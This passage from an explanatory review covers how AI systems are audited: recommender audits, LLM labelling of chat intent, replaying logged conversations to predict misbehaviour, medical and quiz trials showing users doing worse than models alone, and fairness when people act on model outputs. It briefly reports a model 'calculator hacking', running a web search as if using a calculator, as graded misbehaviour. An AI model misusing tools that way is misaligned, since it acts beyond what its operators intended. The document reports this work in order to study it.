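Critics object that scripted accounts leave out the people whose experience matters. All 360 accounts in the YouTube audit, for instance, belonged to fictional men aged 30 to 40 with common American names. That choice makes sense for isolating the effect of politics, but the results don't show what YouTube recommends to a 14-year-old girl. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, most of the studies it covers did not consider personalisation, and only two recent ones used a browser plug-in to follow real users.

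The objection is strongest where harm is concentrated in a few people. In the Google study, about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all engagement with unreliable news. A script based on a typical user would miss these people, but one designed to represent them may exaggerate their behavior. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that some audits assume a far higher concentration of extreme videos than any real user watches.

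Scripted accounts don't fully remove the influence of human aims, because a recommender learns from everyone's clicks. Even a brand-new account receives recommendations shaped by millions of other people. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that automated accounts received more Republican than Democratic content. It compares their actual feeds with models of what they would have received if TikTok had chosen videos only by views, likes, shares and similar measures. The comparison helps show whether popularity explains the skew. Even if it does, an auditor could reasonably hold TikTok responsible, because TikTok decides how much popularity counts.

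Another option is to keep real users and control the recommender. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants used an imitation of YouTube and chose from four videos at a time. For some, most of the options shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. This design accounts for both the recommendations and users' choices. The effects on political attitudes were limited, but each participant watched at most five videos in one session, which is too short to detect a gradual change.

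Gradual change is a problem for all of these designs, because a system can influence what its users want later. In the simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each user's consumption became narrower over time, however much they relied on recommendations. Yet the users who relied on them most could appear to have the most varied consumption at the end. Comparing heavy and light users only once would therefore be misleading about the direction of the change.

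This feedback also affects the choice of baseline. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measures amplification by comparing the share of recommended items that carry a content warning, such as for gore, with the share in the user's history. By this measure, personalised recommenders amplified sensitive content less than simpler ones that picked the most popular items or picked at random. The result is useful if the history reflects what the user wanted. But if an earlier recommender had drawn them towards gore, the gore in their history would raise the baseline, and a system that kept recommending it at the same rate would show no amplification.

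Recommendations can also outlast the aims that produced them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had accounts play 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's. Far-right recommendations had essentially disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 more videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. An audit of that homepage would partly measure the user's earlier aims.

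### Inferring intent from chat logs

Chatbot logs contain much more evidence of intent than viewing histories do, since users often explain what they want. Researchers usually have another language model label the conversations, but these labels are moderately accurate at best.

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a field experiment that gave users chatbots with different personas. Two research assistants labelled 1,600 first sessions by intent without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels differed from the automatic ones in 16.1% of cases, mostly where the opening message was short or ambiguous, or had several aims. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a model sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing. The model found most of the conversations that people had labelled as expressing,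 but only 35% of the ones it put in that category belonged there.

Accuracy can also depend on which conversations the researchers check. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, reports that a model's labels matched those of two human annotators 52% and 39% of the time. The checked sample was not representative of the conversation log, and when the researchers reweighted it to match the log, they estimated agreement at 72% and 81%.

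Some disagreements between automatic and human labels may have no right answer. *LLM Coding Agents as Collaborative Partners for Behavioral Labeling in Educational Dialogue Analysis* (2026) examined cases where automatic labels for student conversations differed from the human consensus. In 38% of these cases, the student's intent was ambiguous, and the human coders had disagreed too. In another 22%, the student's intent changed partway through, so no single label would have been right. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, labels one randomly chosen message per conversation. The labelling model also receives three other messages, because a request like "give me 10 more" makes no sense by itself.

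Even modest labelling errors can undo the benefit of reweighting. Suppose a labeller puts 16% of each kind of request to models A and B in the wrong category. Of 10,000 requests to B, 9,500 are ordinary, so 1,520 ordinary requests are labelled adversarial, along with only 420 that really are adversarial. The mislabelled requests rarely cause failures, so B's failure rate on "adversarial" requests appears to be 8.1% instead of 30%. The same errors reduce A's rate from 20% to 11.8%, which makes A look worse than B at resisting attacks. After reweighting to 10% adversarial, both models appear to fail 2.9% of the time, so A no longer has an advantage.

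The labeller in this example is equally inaccurate for both models. The persona experiment also found nearly equal error rates (16.3% and 16.0%), which is reassuring in that case because the experimenters assigned the personas, so both groups should have had about the same mix of aims. When users choose their own model, the mixes differ, and equal error rates no longer protect the comparison from bias.

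### Replaying logged conversations

An auditor can avoid labels by giving two models the same requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations the same way to check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

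Replay was compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts reflect the aims of the people who collected them more than those of typical users. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests on the same categories. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

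Williams and colleagues also measured how much error came from users. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from GPT-5.2's users and from its own users, so that only the conversations differed. The estimated rates changed by a factor of at most about 2.5. Differences between the test environment and the real product, such as in how tools worked, caused larger errors. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a web search as if it were using a calculator. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2.

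A factor of 2.5 is still large enough to matter. If an auditor replayed B's requests through A, A would fail on 1.95% of them, compared with 4.8% of its own users' requests. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of one product, so the users of two rival products could differ more.

Replay still can't show how users would have reacted to the new model's answers. However, Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

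Outside auditors usually have no access to private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. But for six kinds of failure linked to agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat has little agent use, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained two user messages or fewer. OpenAI staff ran both replay studies on OpenAI's models and used OpenAI's models as graders, so independent replication would be valuable.

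### Which uses should count?

Before counting failures, the auditor has to choose which uses the audit covers. Vadlamani and colleagues note that an audit may cover only use "within reason", and that somebody then has to decide what is reasonable. They add that large audits will need software to filter the logs, which introduces its own errors.

Suppose the auditor of models A and B treats attacks as out of scope and counts only ordinary requests. The correct failure rates are 1% for A and 2% for B. With the 16% labelling error from before, the measured rates become 1.9% and 2.3%. Adversarial requests that the filter misses make up less than 5% of A's remaining requests but cause almost half of its remaining failures.

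A filter can also hide failures. If the labeller sees the chatbot's response as well as the request, it may label the request adversarial because the response was so bad. The filter then removes the failure from the audit. Showing the labeller only the user's messages up to that point reduces this risk, though later messages can still reflect earlier bad answers.

Researchers exclude some conversations for good privacy and technical reasons, rather than because of a judgment about what is reasonable. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's coding product, conversations with attached files, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT users can choose for individual conversations. They say their estimates apply best to the conversations that remained. But someone who wants help with something embarrassing or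 illegal might well choose a Temporary Chat, so the exclusions could remove some aims more than others.

Which uses an audit should cover depends on the property it measures. A hospital auditing the accuracy of its diagnostic chatbot can reasonably exclude a doctor's attempts to make it write limericks, but a regulator testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent must include deliberate attempts to get that information. Toxicity is relevant to every use, but Vadlamani and colleagues point out that some tasks provoke bad output more than others, and that teachers planning lessons use a model very differently from software developers. Separate failure rates for each group would let a school and a software company each weight the rates by the mix of uses it expects.

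## Why do people with a capable model often do worse than the model alone?

People using a capable model can do far worse than the model alone, even when they are all trying to do the same thing. In that case, weighting results by use can't explain the gap. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in a trial at Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario and to decide what to do.

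Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each until they all agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

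The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted a participant's list of conditions as correct if at least one was in the answer key. They collected 600 responses per group and put the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

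| | Models alone (average) | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as the chatbot users and was better at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most 48%.

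At identifying conditions, the teams did worse than the models alone and worse than people without them. The simple formula for team accuracy, *A* = *h* + *r*(*m* − *h*), can't produce this result because it always puts the team between the person and the model. But the formula assumes that users receive advice as good as the model's answers in a test, and these users did not. The control group could use the web, so the trial compares chatbots with the usual alternatives and doesn't show how people would have done with no help.

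### Where did the right answers go?

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the right answers were lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

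With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the user. It fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the user's answer.

Part of the first loss came from what users told the model. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say.

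The models' replies also contributed to the poor results. In two transcripts, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In another two, it focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

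Thirty transcripts are too few to show how much of the 29 points is due to users and how much to models, and the split is partly a matter of opinion. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms are important. If a user leaves out a stiff neck and the model doesn't ask about it, an auditor could reasonably blame either one.

The second loss occurred when users chose which of the model's suggestions to keep. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Even when GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition, at most 53% of users named one. Asked to justify their choices, one participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

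The scoring may exaggerate the gap for conditions, because one match was enough, which favors a model that lists five possibilities over a user who lists one or two. Choosing a course of action avoids this problem because users and models each gave a single option. The gap there was much smaller, at about 12 points or slightly more, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

### Why didn't exams or simulated patients predict this?

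Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores on them with the users' results in the scenarios. The exam scores were nearly always higher and largely uncorrelated with the users' results. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while under 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

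The writer of an exam question has already picked out the important findings and put them in medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the step such tests leave out, the interview where a doctor turns a patient's story into a case. This gap explains the first loss well, but it doesn't explain why users ignored correct suggestions.

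Simulated patients should come closer to the results with people, because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, instructed to use plain language and not to invent symptoms. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. An auditor who relied on them would have seen that conversation lowered performance, but would have underestimated the drop by almost half.

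The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios people found hard. When the simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users of GPT-4o did only about 3 points better at choosing a course of action. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. One likely reason is that the same model played every patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied.

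### How a large difference between models can shrink

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, found similar problems with questions that have one right answer. They used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In their main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned a 10-cent bonus per correct answer. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others had to try each question themselves first.

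GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when the researchers tested the models alone. Among workers who went straight to the chatbot, the difference was only 9 points, and among those who answered first it was 5. The team formula gives a rough way to read these numbers. If two groups have the same ability *h* and the same reliance *r*, subtracting one group's formula from the other's gives

$$A_1 - A_2 = r(m_1 - m_2)$$

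By this measure, only 36% of GPT-4o's advantage carried over to the first group of users, and 20% to the second. (Here *r* reflects everything that happened in the conversation, such as badly worded questions, not just willingness to follow advice.) An auditor who saw only the users' scores might conclude that the two models were almost equally good.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user copying the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations where the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the right answer in just 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, so most of the failures did not come from users rejecting a correct answer. Many users had asked a related but vaguer question,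 for example by leaving out information that a maths problem needed.

Users sometimes improved the result. On questions that GPT-4o nearly always got wrong alone but users got right, the model gave the correct answer in about half of the conversations, apparently because the user asked in a more helpful way. Users also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's. Overall, people with Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%. Chang and colleagues used another instance of GPT-4o to classify the conversations, so its errors affect the figures on what happened in them.

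The size of the gap also depends on how the auditor tests the model alone. The models' scores differed from users' scores by 21 points on average when the researchers made the models answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, and by 10 points when the models could answer freely. The test's format therefore accounted for about half of the difference that seemed to come from people.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a theory of why working with people reduces accuracy more for the stronger model. It argues that a team's accuracy depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and on how the person combines the two. GPT-4o's evidence overlaps less with people's than Llama-3.1-8b's does, so people who combine the evidence badly waste more of GPT-4o's. In a simulation, a rule for trusting the AI the right amount recovered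 about 2.6 points for the stronger model and almost nothing for the weaker one. If the simulation is realistic, teaching people when to trust a model would help somewhat, but less than getting the right answer into the conversation.

### Can better simulated users replace people?

Chang and colleagues also built a simulated user from GPT-4o. Like the simulated patients at Oxford, it at first made too few human mistakes, and its scores greatly overestimated how well people would do. They then trained it on real users' conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the others. The table shows how closely each method's scores on individual questions correlated with those of real users.

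| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator was worse than having no simulated user at all. Training helped a lot, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than having none. The training data also came from people doing the same task with the same two models, so an auditor with a new task would probably have to recruit some people anyway, at least to check the simulator.

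### When does a team beat both of its members?

Human-AI teams don't always do worse than their best member. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

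| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, then, AI helped people, but the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better, this is partly arithmetic. The team formula implies that people who can't tell good advice from bad, and don't always follow the AI, will do worse than a better AI would alone. Physicians using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Bean and colleagues note that the same happened to radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI help in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

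The last row is more informative because people did better with an AI that was worse than they were, as the endoscopists did with the colorectal tool. They must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying bird images, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

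The results also depended on the type of task. Teams did worse than their better member when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They may have done better when creating something, such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), but this estimate is based on 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero.

The comparison with the better member is also slightly unfair to the team. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will make one of them score higher in any given experiment, and the team then has to beat that higher score. More importantly, the experiments differed enormously, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular system. The search for studies stopped in June 2023, so the average also provides little evidence about chatbots.

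In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session of 30 trials with no practice, and only ten of the papers included feedback on whether participants' answers were right.

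In experiments where the AI explained its output, teams without feedback did worse than their better member (*g* = −0.31, with a 95% credible interval of −0.48 to −0.11). Teams with feedback tended to do better (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). This may be because people can judge an explanation more easily after seeing when similar ones were wrong. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

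The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is tentative. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the experiments might explain the result. Only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations. According to the supplement to Berger and colleagues' preprint, one study of product reviews and law-school admission questions supplied at least a third of all the results with feedback. Still, the argument applies to the Oxford trial, where each participant saw at most two scenarios. Regular chatbot users might learn to do better, if they ever find out when the chatbot was wrong.

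Choosing cases carefully can also help a team. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. Working separately, people and the AI did equally well on these questions. All three ways of combining them did better than either, with odds of a correct answer about 2.6 to 2.8 times as high.

### Which way does each bias push the result?

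Researchers often attribute poor team results to biases in how people treat advice. Goh and colleagues, for instance, suggested that the physicians in their trial had anchored on their first diagnoses or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation. The earlier formula, with separate switching rates for good advice (*r*₁) and bad advice (*r*₀), at least shows which way each bias should move the score. Suppose again that people are right 70% of the time alone and their errors are independent of the model's.

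| How people treat the model's advice | Team with a 90% accurate model | Team with a 50% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow 60% of good advice and 30% of bad | 84.1% | 68.5% |
| Follow 90% of both | 88.0% | 52.0% |
| Follow 20% of good advice and 10% of bad | 74.7% | 69.5% |

Automation bias raises *r*₀, which always lowers accuracy. But people who defer to a model usually accept more of its good advice too, so deferring can raise the team's score overall. In the second row, following bad advice lowers the score by 6.3 points with the better model and 31.5 with the worse one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study of physicians, started from the hypothesis that AI help would make diagnoses more accurate but also lead physicians to submit more of the AI's wrong suggestions.

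An experiment that gives people wrong suggestions can make automation bias look more harmful than it is in normal use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. It is as if they had abandoned 44% to 75% of the answers they would have got right. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, even abandoning 75% of those answers would reduce overall accuracy by only 6 percentage points (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.75).

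Algorithm aversion lowers *r*₁, and usually *r*₀ too, so the team's score stays close to what people would get alone. With the 90% accurate model, the averse users in the last row score more than 9 points lower than those in the first. With the 50% accurate model, they score a point higher, but ignoring that model wouldn't count as aversion by definition, because its record justifies ignoring it.

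Anchoring means giving too much weight to whichever answer came first. If people form their own opinion first, anchoring lowers both switching rates, which makes it look the same as aversion in the results. This would help explain why GPT-4o's advantage shrank most among the workers who had to answer before using the chatbot. If people see the model's answer first, anchoring raises both rates, which helps with a good model and hurts with a bad one. Anchoring can also affect the advice people get, as when a person who already suspects stress asks the chatbot only about stress.

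### What does it mean if a model makes no difference?

A team result can also show no benefit from a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill that could be misused. Half could use the internet but not chatbots, and the rest could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025.

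Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are far too few to show that the models were useless for this work. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about three-quarters lower to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

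Other measures suggest some benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models completed the step. More of them also succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, *P* = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which they planned only after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

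A chatbot can't do lab work by hand, so the trial had no model-alone group and couldn't measure how much of the model's ability its users benefited from. The models clearly caused some problems, because they often gave wrong DNA sequences. Users may also have failed to spot bad answers or not known what to ask. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, so part of the difficulty may be that people learn manual skills better by watching.

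A result like this could reassure safety auditors too much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because people who are more skilled at using models, or who have better tools, might get more out of them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices who worked only on a computer, with models about as old as those in the laboratory study. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with just the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and the tasks differed from those in the laboratory. Still, the study suggests that the disappointing laboratory result had at least as much to do with the hands-on work as with the models' knowledge.

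### Would newer models change the result?

All the models in these trials are now old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and they expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. A model that asked for missing symptoms could reduce the first loss they found. If nothing changed except the model's accuracy, though, the team formula implies that the shortfall would grow:

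$$m - A = (1-r)(m-h)$$

If people are right 70% of the time on their own and follow the model half the time, a model that is 80% accurate gives a team score of 75%, 5 points below the model alone. Raising the model's accuracy to 96% raises the team's score to 83%, but widens the gap to 13 points.

A search in October 2026 found no trial that compared people alone, a 2026 model alone and the two together. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals did use a 2026 model, GPT-5.4, to query clinical databases. The researchers first asked participants to try the same tasks with four models, but this took too long and tired them out. The researchers eventually chose GPT-5.4 because it beat GPT-5.2 on 45 fixed questions with no users involved. But a model's lead on fixed questions can shrink once people ask their own, as GPT-4o's did in ChatBench.

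## Can a fair model lead to unfair decisions?

Users can change a system's fairness as well as its accuracy. Suppose a company uses a model to screen 1,000 job applicants from each of two groups. The model recommends half of each group for interview. A recruiter then rejects 10% of the recommended applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B, and interviews the rest.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
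|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the model | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Interviewed | 45% | 35% | 0.78 |

US regulators use the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. The model passes with a ratio of 100%, but the company's decisions fail. An auditor who tested only the model would find no disparity, and one who saw only the interview list might blame the model.

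A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove unfairness. The recruiter may have noticed that more of the recommended applicants in group B lacked a licence the job requires. Chance can also produce a low ratio in a small sample. With 100 applicants per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap would run from about −3.5 to 23.5 points.

A recruiter can also interview people the model did not recommend. If *q* is the share of a group that the model recommends, *d* the share of those whom the recruiter rejects, and *u* the share of the others whom the recruiter adds, the group's selection rate is

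$$S = q(1-d) + (1-q)u$$

This lets a recruiter reduce a model's disparity. Suppose another model recommends 50% of group A but only 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. The recruiter rejects 10% of the recommended applicants in both groups, but also reads the applications from group B that the model didn't recommend and adds 10% of those applicants to the interview list. The company then interviews 45% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.84.

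Careless overrides can have a similar effect. If *d* and *u* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is the model's gap multiplied by (1 − *d* − *u*). A recruiter who reversed a random 20% of this model's recommendations would interview 50% of group A and 41% of group B. The ratio, 0.82, would pass the four-fifths rule, although the recruiter had only added noise.

### Hiding gender from the model

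Developers often leave gender or race out of a model to make it fairer. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) argue in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that this can make decisions less fair when a biased person acts on the model's output.

Suppose a recruiter is estimating how applicants would score on a test. He believes men average 65 and women 55, when the true averages are 61 and 59. A gender-blind model predicts an average of 60 for similar applicants. That matches his own overall average, so he has no reason to change either estimate, and the 10-point gap between them remains. A gender-aware model predicts 61 for a man and 59 for a woman, which contradicts his beliefs and moves his estimates towards the true averages.

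In the simplest version of the theory, the average gap in his estimates after he sees the gender-aware model is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\sigma^2\,\delta + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2\,\Delta}{\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2}$$

Here δ is the gap he originally believed in, Δ is the true gap, and *n* is the number of past applicants behind the model's averages, half of them men. Individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, and τ measures how unsure he was about each group's average. With σ = 20, τ = 5 and *n* = 96, he gives his old belief a weight of one quarter and the data three quarters. His estimate of the gap becomes 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points.

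| Average gap between men and women | Gender-blind model | Gender-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses the model's estimates directly | 0 | 2 |
| Biased recruiter uses the model as advice | 10 | 4 |

Removing gender therefore reduces the gap in the first row and increases it in the second. Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version for large samples, in which the gender-aware model also makes the biased person more accurate. The proof needs several assumptions:

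- The person overestimates the true gap. By the same formula, a recruiter who underestimated it would produce a larger gap with the gender-aware model.
- The person wants to be accurate and revises beliefs rationally. More information won't help if a recruiter simply prefers men, or if no evidence could change his mind.
- The training data are unbiased. If past discrimination lowered women's recorded scores, a gender-aware model would pass that on.
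- Fairness means giving similar estimates to men and women who are otherwise alike. Other standards, such as equal error rates, could lead to a different conclusion.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, whose results they call preliminary. They asked 1,241 online participants to guess how people had scored on a maths test from their age, gender and education. Each participant also saw an average score for similar test-takers, calculated either for men and women together or for each gender separately. When the researchers weighted the profiles to match the real test-takers, participants who saw the joint averages guessed lower scores for women than for men, although women had done better. Among participants who saw the separate averages, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

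The unweighted results complicate this apparent support for the theory. The experiment's profiles included equal numbers of men and women at each level of age and education, and participants with the joint averages rated men and women about equally. Separate averages led them to rate women higher, which was more accurate but widened the gap. This unweighted comparison better matches the theory's definition of fairness. The formula can explain the result, because these participants had underestimated a real difference, but the experiment did not show that gender information reduces disparity between otherwise similar people.

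### Do people use the same score differently?

People may follow a model's advice more readily for one group than another, even when they have no false belief for the model to correct. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *Disparate Interactions* with 554 online workers in the US. Each worker read descriptions of 25 real criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Some workers also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race or gender. The model was well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks matched how often defendants broke the terms of release.

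Because both groups of workers judged the same 500 defendants, the researchers could measure how far the score moved people:

$$I = \frac{t-c}{r-c}$$

Here *c* is the average estimate without the score, *t* is the average with it, and *r* is the score. If people estimate 30% alone and 37% after seeing a score of 40%, the influence is 0.7. Influence is the same fraction as reliance in the team formula, applied to estimates of risk instead of accuracy.

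| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was below unaided estimates | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Influence when the score was above unaided estimates | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Estimates higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Estimates lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Workers lowered their estimates about equally for Black and white defendants when the score was lower, but a higher score raised them more for Black defendants. Green and Chen call such effects disparate interactions. The difference in influence was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but its practical effect was small. When the score was higher, seeing it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not quite significant.

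Race had no significant effect on workers' departures from the score once the researchers accounted for the rest of the defendant's profile. Workers went above the score more often for people with many earlier arrests or convictions, which were more common among Black defendants. The score already included those records, so the workers were in effect counting them twice. Telling workers what the score includes might fix this, but an instruction to ignore race would not.

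The experiment also gives a reason not to attribute all of the disparity to the interaction. Workers who saw the score wrongly predicted trouble for 18.3% of Black defendants who caused none, compared with 9.0% of white defendants who caused none. The model alone and workers who did not see the score also had higher false positive rates for Black defendants. Seeing the score improved workers' predictions by about the same proportion for both groups.

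Results from online workers may not hold for judges, and the evidence from courts is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that used risk scores to set a recommended default. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), Albright's results suggest that the judges' decisions were more unequal than both the recommendations and the judges' own earlier decisions.

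But Green and Chen describe another analysis of Kentucky, which found that a 2011 law requiring risk assessments had no effect on racial disparities. The assessments recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling again. Judges who override that many recommendations can substantially increase or reduce disparities, so the effect is hard to predict from the recommendations alone.

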